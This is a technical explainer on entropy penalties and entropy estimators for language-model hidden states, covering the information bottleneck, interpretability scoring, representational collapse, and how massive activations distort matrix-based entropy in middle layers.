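# Entropy penalties on internal representations and the interpretability of language models

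## What an entropy term controls, and what counts as an interpretable concept

An entropy penalty on internal representations is a term in a neural network's training objective that penalizes some measure of how varied or uncertain the network's internal activity is. For language models, the hope is that training with this penalty will leave a few clear concepts that people can find and name. How reasonable that hope is depends on which entropy the term lowers, because several different quantities are called entropy, and a network can lower some of them without forming any concepts.

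A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the network computes one vector per token, the hidden state, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From the last hidden state it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training lowers the next-token loss: the average, over a large body of text, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. An entropy penalty changes the objective to

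total loss = next-token loss + λ × (entropy term)

At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the same reduction in entropy can offset a larger loss of predictive accuracy.

### Four quantities with similar names

When a network processes an input X drawn at random from the text, its hidden states, or some code computed from them, form a random variable Z, called the representation. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) treats language models this way, with the context as X and the text that follows it as the target Y.

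The marginal entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) measures how spread out the representation is over all inputs. Penalizing it pushes the model to use fewer distinct codes, or to assign most inputs to a few of them.

The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the input X is known, averaged over inputs. If the network computes a discrete Z deterministically, H(Z|X) is already zero, so penalizing it has no effect. If the network adds noise, the penalty pushes it to add less, but does not discourage it from keeping every detail of the input in Z.

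The mutual information I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) measures how much information the representation Z contains about the input X. Penalizing it encourages the network to discard some of that information, either by giving several inputs the same code or by adding so much noise that the code no longer depends on the input.

Per-input spread is the entropy of the units' shares of total activation on a single input, where each unit's share is the size of its activation divided by the sum of all the sizes. It is zero when only one unit is active and log₂ n when n units are equally active and the rest are inactive. Penalizing it encourages sparse activity on each input, regardless of how activity varies across inputs.

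All four differ from the entropy of the model's output distribution, which measures how uncertain its next-token predictions are. Language model researchers often call this quantity just "entropy". Penalizing it makes the predictions more confident but doesn't necessarily simplify the model's internal representations.

A further problem is that hidden states are continuous. The continuous version of H(Z), differential entropy, changes when the vectors shrink, whereas mutual information does not, as Li and Eisner (2019) note in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*. Halving every coordinate of a 1,000-dimensional hidden state lowers its differential entropy by 1,000 bits without losing any information. Any practical penalty therefore needs an estimator that shrinking the vectors cannot lower, and the choice of estimator matters. Discrete codes are enough for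 working out what the quantities reward.

### Eight words and five codes

Suppose eight words are equally likely: four animals (cat, dog, sheep, wolf) and four tools (axe, drill, saw, wrench). Learning which word occurred gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and learning only whether it was an animal or a tool gives 1 bit. Here are five ways to encode the words, with values in bits.

| Code | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Information about the word | Information about animal or tool |
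|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate code for each word | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| One code for animals, one for tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two codes, each for two animals and two tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same code for every word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin flip between two codes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on H(Z) ranks the constant code best and the one-to-one code worst, with the three two-code schemes tied in between. A penalty on H(Z|X) is zero for every scheme except the coin flip. A penalty on I(X;Z) ranks the constant code and the coin flip equal best, even though the coin flip is pure noise.

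The second and third rows differ only in columns computed with the animal/tool labels. All 35 ways to divide eight words into two groups of four have a marginal entropy of 1 bit. One is the animal/tool split, 16 put three animals with one tool and keep about 0.19 bits of information about the category, and the remaining 18 keep none. Training on H(Z) alone does not favor the animal/tool split over the other 34, and it would not stop at two codes anyway, since a single code has lower entropy.

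Per-input spread can differ between codes that have the same H(Z). If each word has its own unit, so that exactly one of eight units is active at a time, the spread is zero and H(Z) is 3 bits. If the same words are encoded as eight different patterns of +1 and −1 across all eight units, the spread is 3 bits and H(Z) is still 3 bits. Output entropy can move in the opposite direction to H(Z). Under the constant code, H(Z) is zero, but the best available guess about the category is fifty-fifty, so output entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. Under the one-to-one code, H(Z) is at its maximum and output entropy can be zero.

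### Letting the task decide

What breaks the tie is a second variable that fixes which information is worth keeping. This was the central move of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. They observed that one can always shorten a code by throwing away detail, so shortness alone cannot say what makes a good code. Their example is speech: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but someone trying to identify the speaker needs other parts of the same wave. They proposed to minimise

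I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where Y is the variable to predict and β sets how much a bit of relevant information is worth. At β = 0 every input goes to a single point. As β grows without limit the code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, replaced the first term with the marginal entropy:

H(Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The two objectives differ by exactly H(Z|X), which the original subtracts from its penalty and the variant does not. Tishby and colleagues had remarked that the entropy of the codebook is normally not the quantity to minimise. The disagreement is about what the code is for. I(X;Z) measures the bits that must pass from input to code, and H(Z) measures the bits needed to store the code. For someone hoping to read the code afterwards, H(Z) seems the more natural quantity to penalise, since noise in the encoder makes reading harder,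 but neither paper tested readability.

The optimal encoder for the variant turns out to have no randomness. It sends each input x to the code z with the largest value of

log q(z) − β D[p(y|x) ‖ q(y|z)]

where q(z) is the share of inputs already using that code and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the code's predictions about Y fit this input. The first term makes popular codes more popular, and the second keeps together inputs that predict the same thing. Strouse and Schwab compared the two methods on random synthetic problems with 256 inputs and 32 target values. Both did about equally well by the original objective. But when β was small the original method consistently found the noisy solution, scattering each input evenly over all the codes, so that H(Z) ended up larger than the entropy of the input. The deterministic method put everything into one code instead.

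Ordinary training already supplies the predictive half of these objectives. Next-token loss is a form of cross-entropy loss, and lowering cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y), as Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, set out. Next-token loss plus λH(Z) is therefore close to the deterministic bottleneck with λ = 1/β. (Papers differ on where the weight goes; in Li and Eisner's version, as in that of Kolchinsky and colleagues, β multiplies the compression term and plays the part of λ here.)

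Suppose the task is to label each of the eight words "animal" or "tool", and the predictor makes the best use of whatever code it gets. With the entropy weight λ at 0.5, the animal/tool code has a total loss of 0.5 bits, which is half of its 1 bit of entropy, since it leaves no prediction error. The constant code has a loss of 1 bit, all of it prediction error, and the other three codes have a loss of 1.5 bits each. The meaningful split has the lowest loss because it matches the task. If the task were instead to say whether each word begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, the best code would group cat, dog, axe and drill together, and the animal/tool split would be useless.

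When λ = 2, the constant code still has a loss of 1 bit, but the animal/tool code has a loss of 2, so training that finds the optimum gives every word the same code. The optimum switches abruptly at λ = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved for the original bottleneck that whenever the target is a function of the input, as the category is a function of the word, a code that copies the target is optimal for every weight from 0 to 1. Varying λ in this setting will not produce concepts at different levels of detail, such as pets and livestock or hand tools and power tools, because a finer code adds entropy without improving prediction. Kolchinsky and colleagues also showed that every point of the optimal trade-off between compression and prediction has trivial solutions, such as a code that copies the label some fraction of the time and otherwise emits a fixed symbol. The same problems affect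 the H(Z) variant, and they persist approximately when the target is almost a function of the input.

It is less clear how far this result applies to language models. Predicting the next token requires many more distinctions than telling animals from tools, and the same context can continue in different ways. But Conklin and colleagues point out that many contexts occur only once in the training data, so each of those trivially determines its recorded next token. The theorem also describes global optima, which real training may never reach. It does show that an optimally compressed representation isn't necessarily interesting.

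### The older hope: minimum entropy and sparse codes

The idea that low entropy should bring out the structure of the world predates language models and comes from neuroscience. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from the problem of an animal judging whether an event predicts reward. The animal has to know how often the event happens anyway. If the units of its sensory code vary independently, it can work out how often any combination occurs from the frequencies of the single units. Looking for a minimum-entropy code is a way to find such units. The paper shows how to approximate one for keyboard characters by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples of a 7-bit code.

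Barlow wanted to minimise the sum of the single units' entropies while holding the joint entropy H(Z) fixed, so that no information is lost. The sum is never smaller than the joint entropy, and equals it only when the units are independent. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, complained that people kept confusing his reversible recoding with selective coding, which discards information permanently. A penalty on H(Z) is a form of selective coding.

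Even the reversible version does not determine what the units mean. Three yes/no units are enough to represent the eight words. Any one-to-one assignment of the eight on/off patterns to the words makes the units independent, with a summed entropy of exactly 3 bits. Only a small fraction of the 40,320 possible assignments have a unit that stands for "animal".

Barlow came to think that he had put too much weight on compression, and concluded that the best code depends enormously on what it is for. Compact codes tend to have many units active at once, so often no unit is active only for the thing of interest, which makes it hard to count how often that thing occurs. In the simpler of the two models he cites, reliably counting R different states takes about R units, although log₂ R would be enough to tell them apart. For the eight words, that means eight units, one per word, instead of three,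 and the summed entropy rises from 3 bits to about 4.3. The more readable code is therefore more redundant in this example.

Sparse coding instead penalizes how widely the representation of each input is spread across units. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a model to reconstruct small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. They minimized the reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty that is higher when the weights are spread over many patterns. If the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, a weight vector of length 1 has a penalty of 1 when only one weight is nonzero and about 1.41 when two equal weights are. The learned patterns were small, oriented and edge-like, resembling the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex. The average entropy of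 an individual weight fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance.

This is probably the best early evidence that a low-entropy objective can find structure nobody put in by hand. But the objective relied on a reconstruction term to keep the information, the images did have sparse structure, and success meant resemblance to cells in the brain. The work did not consider whether an edge detector counts as a concept.

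### What would show that a unit carries a concept

Suppose someone claims that a feature, meaning a unit or direction in a trained model's representation, stands for "animal". Evidence for the claim would be that a short description predicts when the feature is active, on text not used to write the description. The feature should have high precision, the fraction of its activations that occur on text about animals, and high recall, the fraction of text about animals on which it is active. Forcing the feature on should also make the model write about animals.

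A description can have high precision without high recall, or the reverse. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but misses the cases with "won't". In the eight-word example, "animal" perfectly describes a unit for the second code in the table. For a unit that is active on cat, wolf, drill and saw, the same word has a precision and recall of one half. Listing those four words would describe that unit perfectly, which is why the description has to be short.

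Language models have thousands of units per layer, so researchers use other language models to describe the units and check the descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual form of the automated interpretability score. GPT-4 reads text excerpts marked with how strongly a neuron in the older model GPT-2 responded to each token, and writes a short explanation. GPT-4 then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A score of 1 means the predictions match the rises and falls exactly, and 0 means the explanation doesn't help predict them. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and acknowledged that GPT-4 explained them less well than people did. A low score can therefore mean that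 the neuron has no clear meaning or that the explanation is poor.

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% of these neurons, which GPT-4 had rated as well explained, and checked whether each was active on all and only the texts its explanation picked out. Error rates were high even for these neurons, and intervening on them showed little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

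Part of the problem is the choice of test text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that simulation usually samples text where the unit is active and over-represents the strongest cases, although such text is less than 0.01% of the total for the sparse features they study. An overly broad description therefore loses little in the score. Their alternatives treat the description as a classifier. In "detection", a model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature from a set that includes inactive ones, so both precision and recall count. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Using both tests is more informative than using either alone, because a description that names the right token but misses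 the context can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection.

They also score interventions. The subject model writes text with and without the feature forced on, and the score is how much more probability a judging model assigns to the feature's description after reading the altered text than after reading the unaltered text. A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in ways that are trivially easy to describe, so they compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they change the output probabilities. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, but it had no simple description in terms of its input and scored 0.6 on detection. Researchers who report only an input-based score could easily dismiss such a feature.

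All these scores are computed on the units that exist, so they can't detect a concept that the representation has lost. Such losses are the main concern with an entropy penalty.

### Total and partial collapse

Collapse is the loss of distinctions that the task needs, either because many inputs receive nearly the same representation or because most of the available directions go unused. In total collapse, every input gets the same vector, which is the optimal result if H(Z) is the only objective. The danger is worse for continuous representations, because differential entropy has no lower bound. Strouse and Schwab note that in the continuous case their objective has a trivial optimum at every β, a single value for all inputs. Total collapse is easy to notice because the model can no longer use its input and the next-token loss rises sharply.

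Partial collapse keeps some of the distinctions a task needs and merges others, so whether a merger counts as collapse depends on the task. The animal/tool code is a perfect compression for sorting words into animals and tools. But a language model has to predict different words after "the dog" and "the cat", such as barking and purring, so for language modeling the same code is a partial collapse. It would still get an excellent interpretability score, because each of its two units has one obvious description.

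An entropy penalty is most likely to remove rare distinctions. Suppose a concept comes up in one token out of 10,000, and losing it raises the prediction loss by 3 bits each time. The average loss rises by 0.0003 bits, too little to see on a training curve. Merging the concept's code into one that covers everything else lowers H(Z) by about 0.0015 bits. With any λ above roughly 0.2, the merger therefore lowers the penalized loss, even though it makes the model worse at prediction. The concept may also be lost permanently. In both bottleneck algorithms that Strouse and Schwab studied, a code that falls out of use at one step never comes back, so the number of codes in use can never grow. Gradient training of a neural network doesn't strictly rule out recovery, but a good average loss is weak evidence that the model has kept its rare concepts.

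## How the entropy of hidden states is estimated

Researchers can't directly compute H(Z), the entropy of a language model's hidden states, because the definition requires the probability of every possible hidden state. They have only a sample of those states, each a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They therefore use estimators that compute easier quantities, and different estimators are sensitive to different properties of the hidden states. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

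### Why direct estimation fails

The obvious method, estimating the density of the hidden states from a sample and computing its entropy, needs far too much data. Splitting each of 100 dimensions in half gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰, so almost all of them stay empty in any practical sample, and hidden states usually have many more dimensions. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that even when added noise smooths the states, any good estimator needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows. In one of their experiments, 4 billion samples were theoretically needed to reduce the error to about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million, having found that more did not change the result.

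Knowing the density would still leave the scale problem of differential entropy, which is partly why Conklin and colleagues work with discrete entropy instead.

Discrete entropy does not depend on how close together distinct hidden states are. If a deterministic network gives every input its own hidden state, each state has the same probability as its input, so H(Z) = H(X). For 10,000 distinct, equally likely contexts, both are ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats at every layer and every training step. Training can move the states closer together or line them up, but H(Z) stays at 9.21 nats until two of them coincide exactly. Goldfeld and colleagues note that in networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, only a negligible set of weights gives two discrete inputs the same state. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite.

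A usable estimate therefore has to treat nearby states as partly or wholly the same, and someone has to choose what counts as near.

### The dispute over compression

That choice was central to a long argument about whether networks compress their inputs during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) sorted the activations of small networks into bins and found that I(X;Z) first rose and then fell. Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but replaced tanh, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. I(X;Z) no longer fell, as *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts.

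Binning can make a single unit's estimated entropy fall or rise during training while its true entropy stays constant. For example, a unit might multiply four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, by a weight that grows from 0.5 to 5 during training. With tanh, the outputs start at −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91, which fall into four different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. By the end, they are all within 0.0001 of −1 or 1 and occupy only two bins, so the estimate drops from 1.39 to 0.69 nats. With ReLU, the outputs start at 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 and end at 0, 0, 5 and 15. If 20 equal bins cover the range from 0 to 15, the first three outputs share a bin at the start but only the first two do at the end, so the estimate rises from 0.56 to 1.04 nats. The true entropy is 1.39 nats for tanh and 1.04 nats for ReLU throughout.

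According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Saxe and colleagues set the upper edge of their bins at the largest activation in all of training. The paper also quotes a reply they received: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly." *Adaptive Estimators* again reported compression, using estimators that adapt to the activations.

Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin size for the original tanh network, which has 4,096 equally likely inputs. As the bins shrank, the estimate approached the true value, a constant ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. They concluded that the binned estimate measures clustering, or how tightly the network groups the states of inputs from the same class.

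Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit while the network ran, so that the mutual information between the input and the hidden state, I(X;Z), could actually change. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that in earlier studies any noise had been only part of the measurement. With noise in the network itself, I(X;Z) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. It fell during training in some experiments but not in others, and it tracked clustering in both cases. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the average number of errors (51, against 50 without noise), but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to 2,200. The value of I(X;Z) also depends on the noise level, and Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes chose more noise than was best for the network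 because less would have required more samples.

### What an estimate can guarantee

Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that for N of 50 or more this number is, with probability at least 0.96, no larger than

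2 ln N + 5 nats

A million samples can therefore certify about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 200 bits would take around 10²⁹ samples.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. It starts with a distribution over an enormous number of outcomes and replaces all the rare ones with a pool whose size is a fixed multiple of N². A sample of N draws will probably contain no repeats among the rare outcomes of either distribution, so the pattern of repeats can't distinguish the two. But the entropy of the second distribution is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, so a lower bound on entropy that is valid for both can't exceed that.

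It doesn't apply to upper bounds or to methods that assume something about the distribution. Any probability model q of a discrete representation Z gives an upper bound on H(Z), because the average of −ln q(z) is never below H(Z). An upper bound is more useful than a lower bound as a penalty, since reducing it reduces the maximum possible value of H(Z). The variational penalties in a later section use this type of bound on I(X;Z).

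### Hard binning

The simplest of the three main estimators counts how often each dimension takes values in each interval. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, applied it to small transformers that translate sentences into formal expressions and database queries:

1. For each of the D dimensions, find the smallest and largest values in the sample, and cut the range between them into equal bins.
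2. Compute p(d,n), the share of hidden states whose value in dimension d falls into bin n.
3. Compute the entropy of each dimension and average over dimensions:

H = −(1/D) Σ_d Σ_n p(d,n) ln p(d,n)

Small samples leave some bins empty by chance and make the entropy estimate too low. Conklin and Smith apply the Miller–Madow correction, which adds the number of occupied bins minus one, divided by twice the sample size. With 100 occupied bins and 1,000 samples, this adds about 0.05 nats.

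This version takes little compute, but averaging over dimensions ignores how they depend on each other. If two units are each on half the time, their average entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 nats whether they always agree or are independent, although their joint entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.39 in the second. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby binned all dimensions jointly, which turns each vector into a string of symbols. With 16 dimensions and 50 bins, there are about 10²⁷ possible strings. In a wide layer, nearly every state gets its own string, so the estimate is close to the logarithm of the sample size.

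Memory is another problem. The largest model that Conklin and colleagues studied has 64 layers and 5,120 dimensions, so one text of 512 tokens produces 168 million numbers. The usual way of assigning them to 50 bins multiplies the number of values to store by 50. Clustering the states and treating each cluster as a bin takes less memory, but it would have required a separate clustering for each of the 64 layers at each of 150 training checkpoints.

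Entropy estimated by hard binning can't serve as a training penalty because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A small change to a hidden state leaves every bin's count the same unless a value crosses the edge of a bin. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead computes entropy from learned binary codes.

### Soft entropy

Soft entropy replaces the bins with random reference directions and assigns each state to all of them by degrees. Conklin introduced it in a thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), as a differentiable relaxation of binning and clustering. For one layer, the steps are:

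1. Divide each hidden state by its length: z̄ = z / ‖z‖.
2. Draw m random directions w₁, …, w_m, each of length 1.
3. Compute the cosine z̄·w_i between the state and each direction.
4. Turn the cosines into shares with a softmax at temperature ε: a_i(z) = exp(z̄·w_i / ε) / Σ_j exp(z̄·w_j / ε).
5. Average the shares over all hidden states in the sample: p_i = mean of a_i(z).
6. Take the Shannon entropy: H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

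A small example has two dimensions, four reference directions (east, north, west and south) and ε = 0.5. A state pointing east gets shares of 0.78, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10. If every state points east, these are also the averages, and the soft entropy is 0.73 nats. If half the states point east and half west, it is 1.21. If the states are split equally among the four directions, it reaches its maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. Total collapse doesn't give zero, because the softmax spreads even a single state over several directions.

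The temperature has to depend on the dimension. Random directions in a d-dimensional space have cosines of about 1/√d, so at a fixed temperature the states of a wider model would look more evenly spread for no other reason than its width. Conklin and colleagues choose the temperature so that the greatest possible concentration matches the range of the estimate, from 0 to ln m. To a good approximation this gives

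ε = 1 / √(2d ln m)

For 4,096 dimensions and their usual m of 100, ε is about 0.005. A typical cosine is 0.016, about 3 times ε, and this ratio is the same for any width.

The estimator computes only m dot products and a softmax per state, so nearly all of the computation goes into running the model. It processes states as they come, without needing to store them. Every step is differentiable. To estimate H(Z|X), Conklin and colleagues apply the same steps to the states that share a label, such as the current token.

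Soft entropy ignores the length of the hidden states. Conklin and colleagues defend this by citing work suggesting that length mostly encodes word frequency. Soft entropy also reduces each state to 100 cosines, one for each random direction. In a 5,120-dimensional layer, two normalized states that differ only in the 5,020 dimensions orthogonal to these directions get identical shares, though few real differences will avoid all 100 directions. The estimate also can't exceed ln 100 = 4.61 nats, half the entropy of 10,000 distinct contexts. Conklin and colleagues claim only that the estimate is comparable between models on the same data, not that it recovers the true entropy. When they halved the number of directions to 50, the values changed but the pattern over training did not.

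### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy measures how many directions a set of hidden states occupies, and how evenly. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use it to compare the layers of language models. Write N hidden states as the rows of a matrix Z with D columns, and then:

1. Compute the similarity matrix K = ZZᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of states i and j.
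2. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_r of K that are above zero.
3. Divide them by the trace of K, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the states: p_i = λ_i / tr(K). These shares add up to 1.
4. Take the Rényi entropy of order α:

S_α = (1/(1−α)) ln Σ p_i^α

As α approaches 1, S_α becomes the Shannon entropy −Σ p_i ln p_i, which Skean and colleagues mostly use. Larger values of α give more weight to the largest eigenvalues. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, S_α is ln k for every α, so e^S₁ can be read as an effective number of directions.

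Two states of length 1 with cosine c have eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. If they are at right angles, S₁ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If their cosine is 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and S₁ is 0.33 nats. If they are identical, S₁ is 0.

The matrix-based entropy is also zero if the hidden states point in exactly opposite directions. A model could put every animal at +v and every tool at −v, which keeps 1 bit about the category and makes it very easy to read, but the matrix-based entropy would be the same as if all the words had one hidden state. It doesn't estimate the H(Z) of the eight-word example because it ignores sign and, more generally, how many distinct states lie along a direction.

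The entropy estimate also depends on which hidden states are used. Skean and colleagues compute a "prompt entropy" from the tokens within one text, and a "dataset entropy" from the average hidden state of each of many texts. A low prompt entropy means that the tokens of one text share directions, but different texts may still be easy to tell apart.

Matrix-based entropy is differentiable except in degenerate cases, so a training penalty can use it directly. Computing K takes about N²D multiplications, and finding its eigenvalues takes about N³ more. With α = 2 the eigenvalues aren't needed, because Σ p_i² is the sum of the squared entries of K divided by the square of its trace.

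### Why it can't align concepts with neurons

Rotating all the hidden states together means multiplying Z by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The similarity matrix of the rotated states is

(ZQ)(ZQ)ᵀ = ZQQᵀZᵀ = ZZᵀ

This is the original K. The eigenvalues and the trace are therefore the same, and so is S_α for every α.

Suppose one unit is active only for animals and another only for tools, so that the two hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units then respond to both concepts, but the matrix-based entropy is still 0.69 nats. A penalty on this entropy has no gradient along a rotation, so it can't push training toward the monosemantic version. If training with such a penalty aligns concepts with neurons, another part of the objective or the architecture must be responsible.

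Rotating the states doesn't change soft entropy on average either, because it is equivalent to rotating the random reference directions the other way. The plain coding rate, covered in a later section, also depends only on the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ.

Binning each dimension separately makes the entropy estimate depend on the axes. Conklin and Smith call their estimate invariant to linear transformations, which holds for stretching or shifting single dimensions but not for rotations. For example, suppose the hidden states are the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with three bins per dimension. In each dimension, half the points fall in the middle bin and a quarter in each outer bin, so the entropy is 1.04 nats. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension takes only two values, each for half the points, and the entropy falls to 0.69 nats.

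### One long hidden state

If 100 hidden states all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, K is the identity matrix, each eigenvalue has a 1/100 share of the total, and the entropy is ln 100 = 4.61 nats. If one state becomes 100 times longer without changing direction, its eigenvalue becomes 10,000 while the other 99 stay at 1. Its share is then 10,000/10,099, or 99%, and the entropy falls to about 0.10 nats.

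| Length of the one state | Its share of the trace | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.61 | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.98 | 20 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.0015 | 1.0 |

All 100 states are still at right angles to each other, and a linear classifier could still tell them apart perfectly. Soft entropy doesn't change. Training could therefore bring a penalty on matrix-based entropy almost to its minimum by lengthening one hidden state, without changing how the model represents anything else.

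### The entropy drop in the middle layers

Something similar happens in ordinary language models. Skean and colleagues found that matrix-based entropy falls sharply in the middle layers of models trained to predict the next token and recovers toward the final layers, which they call a compression valley. The change was milder in BERT, which learns to fill in masked words. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found a fall and a later rise in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

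Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced most of the valley to a single token, so the valley need not mean that the model has reduced its input to a few concepts. In the models they examined, the hidden state of the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, develops enormous values in a few dimensions, known as massive activations. The length of this vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy drops at the same layer. Many attention heads also start to put most of their weight on this token, which makes it an "attention sink".

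They proved that the drop has to follow. Let M be the squared length of the first hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. Let α (no relation to the Rényi order) be the average squared cosine between the first state and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue is the largest total squared projection of the states onto any one direction. Projecting onto the direction of the first state already gives M + αR, so the largest eigenvalue is at least that. Its share of the trace is then at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1), and once p is large the entropy is at most

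−p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) + (1−p) ln(r−1)

where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. In the example with 100 states, M is 10,000, R is 99 and α is 0, and the bound gives exactly the 0.10 nats in the table. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, the bound nearly matched the measured entropy throughout the middle layers, with α contributing little. The length of one state was enough to account for almost the whole drop.

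An intervention in Llama 3 8B by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports this. They removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, which is the source of the massive activation. The entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the drop disappeared only when all of the stages were removed. Attention sinks are less closely tied to massive activations. In some models the sinks remained even when the entropy no longer dropped, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing a model's normalization can suppress massive activations while preserving the sinks.

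According to the same paper, massive activations and normalization together produce hidden representations that are nearly constant and work like extra parameters of the model. If so, the reported entropy of a middle layer depends mostly on the length of a vector that carries almost no information about the text.

The low entropy is weak evidence that the middle layers lose distinctions among the other tokens, and probes by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest otherwise. The hidden states that work best for classification and retrieval come from 25–75% of the way through the network, where the entropy is lowest, and they beat early and late layers by 10–20%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still describe the middle layers as compressing information, and they may be right. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also argues that once massive activations form, they reduce the diversity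 of representations.

In *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026), the normalized entropy of a standard 2-billion-parameter model fell to near zero in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the token representations had collapsed into a low-rank subspace, but a few very long states would produce the same near-zero entropy without any collapse. A variant with narrower middle layers kept a higher entropy and had a slightly lower prediction loss, 2.726 against 2.751. The entropy of the narrow layers is hard to compare with that of the standard model, however, because Wu and colleagues included the dimensions that those layers only pass along unchanged.

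### Checks to run beside an estimate

The first check is to divide the largest squared length of any hidden state by the sum of all the squared lengths. This ratio is quick to compute and is a lower bound on the top eigenvalue's share. If it is 0.99, the matrix-based entropy contains very little information about the other states.

The next check is to recompute the entropy without the longest states, or with every state scaled to length 1. In the 100-state example, removing the long state raises the entropy from 0.10 to 4.60 nats, and scaling raises it to 4.61. If the entropy stays low, the other states do share directions. Leaving out only the first token may not be enough, since a model can have several tokens with massive activations.

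Subtracting the average hidden state is also worth trying, because a vector that the model adds to every state counts as a shared direction. For example, adding the same unit vector, orthogonal to all the states, to each of the 100 orthogonal states lowers the entropy from 4.61 to 2.97 nats without changing the differences between them.

A second estimator is useful if it fails in different circumstances from the first:

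| Change to the hidden states | Dimension-wise binning | Soft entropy | Matrix-based entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same factor | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate all together | Can change | Same on average | Same |
| Lengthen one greatly | Usually falls | Same | Falls toward zero |
| Reverse the sign of some | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Add the same vector to all | Same | Can change | Can change |

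Massive activations affect binned entropy as well as matrix-based entropy, so binning is a poor way to check for their effect. With 50 equal bins, if one value in 10,000 is 1,000 times larger than the rest, it stretches the range so far that all the others fall into the same bin, and the entropy of that dimension drops to about 0.001 nats. Soft entropy is a better check on matrix-based entropy when massive activations are present.

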